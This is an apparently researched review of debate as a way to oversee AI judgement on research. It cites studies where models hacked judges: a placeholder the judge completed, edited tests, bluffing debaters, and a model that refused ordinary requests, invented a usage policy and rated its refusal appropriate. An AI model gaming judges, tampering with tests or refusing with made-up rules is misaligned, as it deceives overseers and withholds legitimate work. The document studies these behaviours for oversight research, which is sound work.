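In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. This is worrying when a judge cannot check a model's claims, because the judge then has to go by how convincing the argument sounds, and the model can make a wrong answer sound convincing.

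Consultancy sessions show how much one persuasive adviser can mislead a judge. The figures below cover all the judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

Judges' final beliefs depended heavily on which side the consultant argued. Half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after talking to a consultant who argued against it, and three quarters of those who began with the wrong answer corrected it after talking to a consultant who argued for the right one.

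When a model has an opponent, both sides can persuade the judge, so gains in persuasiveness can cancel out. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a judge starts out undecided, and a model multiplies the odds of the answer it defends by 8 if the answer is right and by 6 if it is wrong. A lone consultant defending the wrong answer leaves the judge 86% sure of it. In a debate, the odds are 8 to 6 in favour of the right answer, so the judge is 57% sure of it. If the models become ten times as persuasive, multiplying the odds by 80 and 60 instead, the lone consultant leaves the judge 98% sure of the wrong answer, but the debate still leaves the judge 57% sure of the right one.

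Debate therefore depends on the advantage that truth gives a debater, which an experiment with one speaker can't measure. The advantage could disappear if, for example, a false claim is simple and its correction is long, or if the judge has a bias that only the dishonest side can exploit. In the example above, if extra skill raised the dishonest debater's factor from 6 to 60 but the honest one's only from 8 to 40, the judge would end up 60% sure of the wrong answer. Training can also leave the two sides unequal, as happened when critics learned to hack judges in mathematics.

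The evidence from two-sided experiments is moderately encouraging. Quanta Magazine reports that in the hidden-text debates by Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised for persuasion, compared with 54% without debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared models of different general ability in a debate game. The side trying to deceive succeeded about as often when it was more capable, while the overseer succeeded more often as its own ability rose. The experiment assumed that both debaters would sincerely try to win.

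In Khan's experiment, however, judges in some of the debates could rely on verified quotations, and a judge of research directions has little comparable evidence. A forum post about a small experiment with an honest and a dishonest debater, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, argues that checking only some claims can make oversight worse. Perhaps judges give too much weight to the claims they can check, which a dishonest debater could exploit by getting those claims right.

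A debater could also mislead the judge with evidence that is true but selective. Holland and colleagues cite recent work in which language models manipulated people's beliefs without making directly false claims. An opponent can supply the missing evidence but has no false claim to refute, so the judge still has to decide which evidence matters more. Michael and colleagues suggest that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complicated for the judge to follow, and the debate may end in a stalemate.

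### What reviewers agree on

Peer review is a natural source of evidence about critiques of research, since reviewers look for faults in a study and decide how much they matter. Recent tests of AI reviewers suggest that finding faults is much easier to score than judging their importance.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted faults in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three models then judged whether each AI-written review had identified each fault. Their judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, as one would expect when the judge only has to compare a review with a record of the planted faults.

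Agreement was lower on how serious a flaw was. In *PRISM* (2026), another benchmark of AI reviewers, 15 senior researchers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored the same extracts from reviews of 25 papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 on which aspects of a paper a review covered, but only 0.33 on novelty and 0.33 on the severity of flaws. *PRISM* describes these disagreements as minor because the severity scores never differed by more than one point. But one point can separate a flaw the researchers should mention from one that makes the study useless, and a judge of a debate about a proposal has to know which it is.

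AI reviewers may also raise the wrong objections. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts. Such a critic would be more useful for finding a missing control than for pointing out that somebody has already done the experiment or that the result wouldn't change anyone's mind.

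### Agreement about proposals

If experts agreed about which proposals were good, developers could use their ratings as an answer key. Four papers from 2026 about AI systems that generate research ideas compare models' ratings with people's: *IdeaScientist*; *Ground, Iterate, Trace*; *The Alien Space of Science*; and *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*.

| Source | What the judges rated | Experts with each other | Models with experts |
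|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaScientist* | Quality of 50 proposals | Correlation of 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three models) |
| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* | Novelty of 98 proposals on language processing | About 0.40, after adjustment | 0.39 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | The better of two research reports | Agreed 58% of the time | Agreed 68% of the time |
| *Night Science* | The more original of two ideas | Not given | Agreed about 72% of the time |

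Models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but neither agrees very well. In *The Alien Space of Science*, two experts who both guessed would have agreed half the time. (They were participants from an online platform with a relevant degree or verified expertise, so leading researchers might agree more.)

The comparison in *IdeaScientist* is somewhat kinder to the models than it looks. It sets the correlation between two individual experts against the correlation between a model and the experts' average, and an average is less noisy than a single rating. If two experts correlate at *r*, a third expert just like them should correlate with their average at

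$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}},$$

which is 0.63 when *r* is 0.56. The best models scored a little below that, although the difference could be chance with only 50 proposals. The estimate in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between the models and people runs from −0.30 to +0.25, and the paper itself warns that this doesn't establish that they are equivalent.

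Even high agreement would not show that the ratings are right. Suppose one report in each pair is better and each expert independently identifies it 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a perfect judge will agree with an expert 70% of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* reports almost exactly these figures. But the same figures would result if the experts shared a preference for, say, longer reports and the model had learned that preference. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

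### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The best evidence on whether such ratings are right comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model, to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

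| Average score out of 10 | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers had rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but this advantage vanished once the projects were finished. The AI ideas then scored slightly lower, although with so few projects the difference is not statistically significant. In most cases, scores for proposals correlated only weakly with scores for finished projects. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers had found more exciting as proposals tended to be less exciting as projects.

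This is a problem for using expert ratings to train or test a judge. A model judge that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would have preferred the AI ideas, and training on its verdicts would have encouraged more proposals of the kind that disappointed. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better. But the result reflects the limits of the human raters as much as those of the model, and human raters have not changed since.

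Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they could see the experiments, and noticed weaknesses they had overlooked in the proposals. A good critic might have pointed out some of these in advance, such as an unrealistic plan for an experiment, but others may be impossible to see until someone has run the experiment. The reviewers had no critic when they read the proposals, so the study can't show how many of the weaknesses a critic could have caught.

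The study is also only partly about research steering. Every idea was small enough to finish in three months, and the researchers had to keep to the proposed method. A decision about a multi-year research programme depends more on what the first results make possible, which you can't learn from a single short project.

### Debates about research ideas

Several AI systems plan research using a process called debate, but its purpose is to produce an idea rather than to help a judge. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), an "Innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "Pragmatist" considers whether they are feasible, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. Another model combines their views into two to four hypotheses. A second panel does the same for the results, and includes a sceptic who questions their statistical significance. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), the models rank anonymous research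 problems and then improve a shared proposal. A moderator lists any unresolved objections as limitations.

These designs address a model's tendency to support the hypothesis it has just proposed. But the models don't compete, and no weaker judge chooses between them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes this cooperative debate from debate used for oversight, and cites several evaluations in which cooperative debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated independent attempts.

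Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to debate training on research ideas, in *Debate as Reward*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, to propose methods for answering research questions taken from papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. Two "analyst" models compared each proposal with the idea in the published paper and discussed whether the methods matched. An "evaluator" then read the discussion and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

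The judges therefore had an answer key, the published method. They decided whether the proposal resembled it, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar proposal is good. A better method would have received no credit. Salimi and colleagues chose this task because models detect similarity more reliably than novelty.

The model still exploited an early version of the judge by leaving a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." in its proposal. The judge, which had been given the published abstract, filled in the right idea itself, compared that idea with the abstract, and awarded the point.

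To choose a better judge, the researchers tested more than fifty sets of instructions and several panel designs on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. A single judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the proposals it accepted were real matches. The final panel had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.30, so it never accepted a false match but missed 70% of the real ones. The perfect precision is uncertain because the panel accepted few proposals. Even if half of the examples were real matches, it would have accepted only about 27, and a panel with a 5% error rate among the proposals it accepts would still have about a one in four chance of making no mistakes in 27. The researchers also chose the panel design using the same examples, which makes its score look better than it would on new ones.

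Experts then rated proposals for 30 open questions that doctoral students had supplied and that had no published answer. The trained model scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 before training. It scored slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). This is encouraging evidence that training on questions with known answers can improve ideas on open ones. However, the trained model could pick the best of ten attempts, and the ratings don't show whether a panel's reward works better than a single judge's. Nobody has carried out the proposals either, and the same kind of score misled reviewers about Claude's ideas.

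The panel was hardly a debate in the sense used for oversight, since no model defended the proposal against an opponent and nobody rewarded the analysts for winning. The researchers also tried versions with a dedicated critic. Adding another analyst and another critic to a four-model panel made it stricter, with a precision of 0.92, but it recognised only 20% of the real matches. Salimi and colleagues conclude that too much criticism pushes a panel towards rejecting good ideas.

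## Does training on verifiable tasks change behaviour on fuzzy ones?

Developers who cannot score fuzzy research could train a model on tasks they can score and hope it also gets better at research. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on mathematics improved open-ended conversation, but less than training on conversation directly. The experiments did not test research judgement. Models that learn to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other situations, and DeepMind's researchers see preventing this as the main reason to train with debate.

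### Training on a stand-in for research

In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Developers can score these predictions by running the tests. To predict the behaviour of many different models, an agent may have to learn what makes a model honest or dishonest, which would help it design experiments.

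The proxy rewards the agent for predicting what the tests measure, which may not be honesty. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to predict whether each of 100 models will pass an honesty test.

| Number of models | On the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Honest | Honest |
| 25 | Honest, because they recognise the test | Dishonest |
| 15 | Dishonest | Dishonest |

An agent with a perfect score predicts that 85 models will pass. Developers who treat a pass as proof of honesty will then trust 25 models they shouldn't. An agent that answered according to how the models behave at work would get those 25 predictions wrong, so training would discourage such answers. In this sense, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the proxy is no better than the honesty tests it relies on.

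The agent might still know more than its predictions reveal. Two agents could both score 100%, one by working out which models recognise tests and the other by noticing which companies' models tend to pass. Probably only the first could design a better experiment. To tell them apart, developers would have to judge the experiments that each agent designs, which is the true task they couldn't score.

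Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict which skills will carry over. The other is to find a better way to evaluate the true task, such as debate. Developers who had accurate debates about research wouldn't strictly need a proxy, but training on the proxy and using debates only to check the result might be more efficient.

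The agent's skill also has to carry over from training to deployment. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because developers can keep training the agent on the work it does once deployed. But that only helps if developers can score the work, so it doesn't solve the original problem.

### The case for broader training

Optimists think models will generalise if their training covers enough different tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, by comparing reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet, could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern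 in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect a crude linear regression.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He told Patel that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, although he gave no figures when pressed. He still had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects many skills to carry over but not all. A LessWrong commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, largely agrees but adds that models often do less well outside the tasks they trained on.

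One weakness of the comparison with GPT-2 is that GPT-2's training covered fuzzy subjects as well as crisp ones. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and a program can score that prediction on any text, including novels and research papers. Adding more verifiable tasks to reinforcement learning still leaves out the tasks that no program can score. Developers can partly fill this gap with rewards based on human preferences, but only where people judge well.

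Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that models' skill at writing is weak evidence that training on verifiable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones. Writing is fuzzy because no program can score good prose, but it is easy to supervise. Developers can train on people's ratings of it or have a model criticise its own drafts. Models' writing skill also has limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, often called "AI slop".

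### Does training on mathematics improve conversation?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far skills carry over by training copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different kinds of questions with different rewards. They trained each copy on about 5,000 questions with the same algorithm. The reward came either from a verifier, as in RLVR, or from a reward model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, where another model judged the responses.

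| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Competition mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

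Training on mathematics alone improved conversation 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain was probably easy to achieve, because the starting model had not been trained to answer requests. A copy trained on only 1,000 chat requests scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, more than the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

Training on more verifiable subjects, as optimists recommend, made little difference. The copy trained with a verifier on many subjects did only slightly better at conversation than the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. This is some evidence against the optimistic view, but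 most of those questions came from science and technical subjects, and Amodei has a much wider range of tasks in mind.

Skills carried over better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. The copy trained on chat requests, without reference answers, improved at mathematics almost as much as the copy trained on mathematics. The largest gains in conversation required both open-ended questions and a reward that could score open-ended answers. Keeping the mathematics problems but replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

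This is discouraging for research, because the most successful method relied on a reward model trained on people's preferences. Such a model is useful for chat because people can usually tell which of two replies is better, but nobody has an equally reliable way to compare two research directions. The experiment therefore supports improving the reward on fuzzy tasks, which is the purpose of debate, more than it supports relying on verifiable tasks.

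Training on verifiable tasks can also undo some of a model's progress on fuzzy ones. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat copy further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

The main pattern held for a model with twice as many parameters and for a second judge, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the judge. The second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 21.9 after chat training and 8.9 after mathematics training, while the original judge gave 61.2 and 29.9. The judges may also give high scores to some of the same features as the reward model, which would favour the chat-trained copy. Yin and colleagues tested only single replies, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, so their results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

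### A more favourable reading of earlier results

A year earlier, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) at Princeton had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, they found that skills from RLVR did not generalise to tasks like drafting essay outlines or making meal plans. They also used a reward model to train models to reason before answering everyday requests, and these models beat ones trained on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average.

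That comparison is somewhat unfair to the mathematics models. Some of them had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, not through RLVR. The Princeton models had also trained on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning. It seems fairer to compare models that went straight from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one on everyday requests, and other researchers had trained another, SimpleRL-Zoo, on mathematics.

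| Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Trained on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Trained on everyday requests | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

On these figures, training on mathematics produced about 80% of the improvement on WildBench, 62% on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly all of it on creative writing. As in Yin's experiment, part of the gain probably came from learning to answer requests at all. The two teams also trained their models differently, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results look more like partial transfer than no transfer.

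*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) warns against treating such positive cases as a general rule. It studies artificial equations about functions that transform strings of text, which let the researchers control how new problems differed from the training problems. How well a model generalised depended on the reasoning strategy it had learned, and changing the strategy improved its results on unfamiliar problems. Checking against an answer key tests only the answer, so a developer might see high scores in training and still not know whether the model had learned a strategy that would work elsewhere.

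Conversation and creative writing are easier to supervise than research. The closest result for research comes from Salimi and colleagues, who trained a model to match published methods. Experts' ratings rose after the training, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the model got better at research or only at writing appealing proposals.

### When cheating spreads

The DeepMind team has a separate reason to think debate could improve a model's behaviour beyond the tasks it trains on. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues imagine a coding agent that discovers it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If the edit earns a reward, training makes the agent more likely to do it again. If this happens often enough, the agent might learn that the ends justify the means and apply that lesson to other work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In a debate, a critic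 could point out the edit, and the agent wouldn't get the reward.

For this purpose, debate would only have to stop developers from rewarding cheating on the tasks they do train on; it wouldn't have to produce accurate verdicts on research directions. Kenton and colleagues consider this use of debate more important than training on special datasets about honesty or scheming. But an agent that has never learned to cheat can still have poor research judgement, so developers would still need accurate verdicts on fuzzy tasks.

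Evidence that cheating spreads comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which Kenton and colleagues cite as showing that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

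The spread seems to depend on how the training presents the cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested inoculation prompting, which describes hacking as acceptable in the training instructions. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The paper then tried to teach a model the same attitude by training it on synthetic documents. The model said that hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even when questioners argued against it, but the documents did not protect it from misalignment as the prompts had. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how its training will generalise.

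Kenton and colleagues did not test whether debate prevents a habit of cheating from spreading. They measured the accuracy of the answers and the judge's verdicts, and left effects on scheming and deception to future work. Debate reduced reward hacking in their mathematics experiments but did not eliminate it, and nobody knows how much cheating can be rewarded before the habit spreads. It is also unclear whether misleading a judge about mathematics has the same effect as tampering with tests.

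Debate might even create some of the problem. One model played both roles in the DeepMind experiments, so the model that a developer deploys has also been trained as Bob. Bob learned to bluff and exaggerate because this won debates, even though his original instructions said that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role. Rewarding a model for doing what it was told not to do is roughly the opposite of inoculation prompting. If the results in *Shallow Beliefs* apply here, it might be safer to tell Bob that one-sided argument is part of the game. Developers could also train the two roles as separate models, although Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory needed for the weights.

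### Why learning to please a judge may carry over easily

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found that tricks for winning over a judge generalise more easily than mathematical skill. They trained on half of their problems, kept the other half for validation, and compared the rewards on the two halves. A model that has partly memorised its training problems earns more reward on them than on the validation problems. This gap was much larger with RLVR than with a model judge, whether or not there was a critic. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap grew a lot with RLVR but only a little with the judge alone.

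A small gap shows only that whatever earned the reward in training also earns it on new problems, and that could be a trick that fools the judge. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues give an intuitive reason why such tricks may generalise more easily than the ability to solve problems. A judge may make the same kinds of mistake on every question, so a trick that works once will work widely, whereas solving a new problem often takes knowledge specific to that problem. They warn that even a few training problems where hacking is rewarded could therefore have a disproportionate effect.

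They say in the main text that they don't understand the gap and are still investigating it. Their analysis of the models' behaviour was partly automated, and they don't know in detail which tricks debate prevents or how those tricks appear in individual solutions. Hacking also can't easily be the whole explanation, because the gap was small with debate too, even though the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer there.

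Part of the difference could be simple arithmetic. Let *a* and *b* again be the probabilities that the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and suppose they are the same for training and validation problems. If the model's accuracy is *p*₁ in training and *p*₂ in validation, the gap in reward is

$$(a-b)(p_1-p_2).$$

With RLVR, every correct answer is accepted (*a* = 1) and every wrong one is rejected (*b* = 0), so a training accuracy of 90% and a validation accuracy of 75% give a gap of 15 points. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the same accuracies give a gap of 6 points. If the model learns to hack the judge until the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, the gap falls below one point, although the model's mathematics generalises no better. To find out whether judge-trained models really generalise better, researchers would have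 to compare training and validation accuracy, which requires an answer key.

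## How can debate be tested on a task that has no answer key?

To test debate on research, experimenters need a way to check verdicts that doesn't depend on the debate itself. Irving and Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can tell whether a debate on such a question reached the right answer. They suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't.

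Irving and Askell add conditions for an informative test. Wrong answers must be plausible, or the honest debater will win no matter how weak the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check some facts. A complete proof of the answer must be too long for the debate, or one debater could write it out. Several substitutes for an answer key roughly meet these conditions, but all of them can mislead.

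### Experts who know more than the judge

One substitute for an answer key is the judgment of experts who know more than the judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes non-experts supervising the model with the help of an oversight method, and experts then evaluating the result. The gap between what the non-experts achieve and what expert supervision would achieve measures how far the method falls short.

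Bowman and colleagues used the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered questions about a story within a time limit and could use an AI assistant however they liked. The researchers warned them that the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one mistake could shape its later answers, and suggested resetting it several times. A separate critic might help with the same problem, since it has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with.

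To test debate on experiment design, computer scientists could judge debates about whether a proposed biology experiment would support its conclusion, and biologists could supply the correct verdicts. If the computer scientists were right 60% of the time without debate and 72% with it, and a second panel of biologists was right 84% of the time, debate would have closed half the gap between the computer scientists and the biologists.

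A disappointing score can have several causes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra help for human judges gave no overall advantage over consulting the model directly. The model was already very accurate, which left little to gain, and experts considered many of the AI-written research guidelines in the second study unhelpful. Judges can also misunderstand the question. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge believed the lying debater because of such a misunderstanding, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

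The larger problem is that sandwiching treats the experts as right. Irving and Askell call an answer that experts agree on "only approximate truth", but good enough for informative experiments. Relying on experts is reasonable for well-understood questions, such as whether an experiment needs a control group. But sandwiching can't show whether debate helps when the experts share a misconception, the case that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

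### Research that has already finished

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using completed research whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. The debaters would see a plan as it stood before the experiment and argue about what the experiment would find. The researchers testing debate would compare the verdict with the published result. Using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates would make more results usable. Bowkis and colleagues also propose giving agents the notes, code and other records of a partly completed project and measuring how well they continue it compared with people.

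The main advantage of this test is that results can contradict expert opinion. Experimenters could ask specialists to predict each result, then check how debate did on the cases that most specialists got wrong. They would also need to include many unsurprising results, because a judge who simply disagreed with conventional wisdom would do well if all the results were surprising.

Published results are a biased sample, though. If 80% of the studies in the test found the effect they were looking for, a judge who always predicted success would be right 80% of the time. Some results will also be wrong, and others may have leaked into the training data through talks or early drafts. A result also doesn't establish whether the study was well designed, since a flawed experiment may reach the right conclusion and a sound one may fail through bad luck.

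### A stronger model as referee

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small debaters with a small judge and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a proxy for the truth. This would be much cheaper than asking experts and would let developers estimate accuracy throughout a training run.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how badly this can go wrong. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a fairly strong model, as the "gold-standard" judge and used its scores to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for training other models to answer ordinary requests.

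When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models learned to exploit them, and the gold-standard judge's scores fell while the training reward rose. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard judge's scores became very high. But one of the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then assess its own refusal as appropriate.

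The small judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model trained this way beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the answers, though the scores alone gave no reason to do so.

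A critic might have exposed the invented policy, so this doesn't show that debate training would fail in the same way. It does show that a high score from a stronger model doesn't establish that debate worked. Neither does agreement among several models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that two models may agree that a response is balanced while an expert would disagree with both. Experimenters who use a stronger referee should compare a sample of its verdicts with experts' verdicts before and after training. They should probably also hide the debate from the referee, because rhetoric that sways the judge might also sway the referee.

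### Faults that the experimenter knows about

Another approach is to keep a partial answer key, as in the rubric-marked mathematics that Elasky and colleagues propose. A rubric scores the reasoning against a list of points that a good proof must establish, so it may undervalue a valid proof that uses a method the rubric's writer didn't expect.

Elasky and colleagues also want to hold debates about long coding sessions, in which an agent takes many actions and sees the result of each. The judge would have to decide whether the agent made undocumented edits, tried to cheat or covered something up. Some of these faults look harmless at each step and can be seen only by comparing steps. If the experimenters planted the faults, they would know what a good critic should find. The test would measure how well a critic can direct a judge through a long record, but it would provide little evidence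 about whether the project was worth doing.

An experimenter could test debate on something closer to experiment design by planting flaws in a sound proposal. For example, they could remove the control group, put test items into the training data, or choose a measure that can't answer the question. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test in which a "red team" prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a "blue team" tries to find them with help from agents. This would produce a list of the errors the blue team misses and show how well different kinds of review work.

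However, the original proposals may contain real flaws. If a critic finds one, the experimenters would wrongly count the objection as a false alarm, so they should have specialists check each objection to an original proposal before scoring it. Planted flaws may also be more obvious than natural ones, and they are limited to mistakes that somebody thought of.

Test results also depend on the proportion of flawed proposals. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones. If half the proposals are flawed, 89% of the rejections are justified, but if only 2% are flawed, 14% are. People may also become less attentive when faults are rare. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as a problem for human auditors. A test full of planted flaws could therefore make judges look better than they would be in ordinary use.

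### Why steering is harder to test

These substitutes suit experiment design much better than research steering:

| Substitute | Use for experiment design | Use for research steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts | Good where specialists agree on what makes an experiment valid | Weak, because experts may share tastes and fashions |
| Finished research | Good for predictions about planned experiments | Usually covers only the direction that somebody chose |
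| Stronger model | Cheap, but needs regular checks against experts | Risky, because few reliable checks exist |
| Proofs marked by rubric | Indirect practice at weighing several faults | Almost none |
| Coding sessions with known faults | Good for checking how an agent carried out an experiment | Little |
| Planted flaws | Good for missing controls, leaks and bad measures | Limited to clear mistakes, such as an impossible plan |

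A judge's good record can be misleading because nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Suppose a laboratory follows a judge's advice on 20 choices between two directions, and 12 of the chosen directions succeed. If 14 of the rejected directions would have succeeded, the laboratory would have done better by going against the judge's advice every time.

A laboratory could pursue both directions in each pair and compare them, but doing this for 200 pairs would take 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. This assumes about 100 hours per project, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Even then, the result would apply only to projects small enough to finish in 100 hours.

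Irving and Askell suggest a kind of partial truth that is easier to obtain. In one study, employers' responses to otherwise identical CVs depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. We can know that the name shouldn't affect the decision without knowing whether the applicant deserves the job. Similarly, a judge's choice between research directions shouldn't depend on which famous laboratory proposed them or which debater spoke first. AISI also calls for experiments on how small changes to the inputs affect oversight methods.

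A protocol that failed such tests would be unfit for steering research, no matter which directions were right. Passing them would be much weaker evidence that it was fit, since a judge who always chose the cheaper direction would be perfectly consistent.

### What honesty earns

Even with reliable labels, the judge's accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so an OpenTrust judge would have been over 90% accurate, even though it would also believe a model that always lied.

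They propose measuring the *agent score difference* instead, which compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one. The experimenters run the protocol twice. In one run they tell the model to defend the true answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other they tell it to defend the false answer, and *p*𝒻 is the probability the judge gives to the false one. The score is

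$$\text{ASD} = \log p_t - \log p_f.$$

If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the model gains nothing by being honest and the score is zero. The score resembles the gap between *a* and *b* in debate training, which determines how much a proposer gains by being right.

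The agent score difference also makes it easier to compare protocols, because it doesn't depend on two things that affect accuracy under consultancy: whether experimenters assign the consultant's answer or let the model choose it, and, if the model chooses, how honest current models are.

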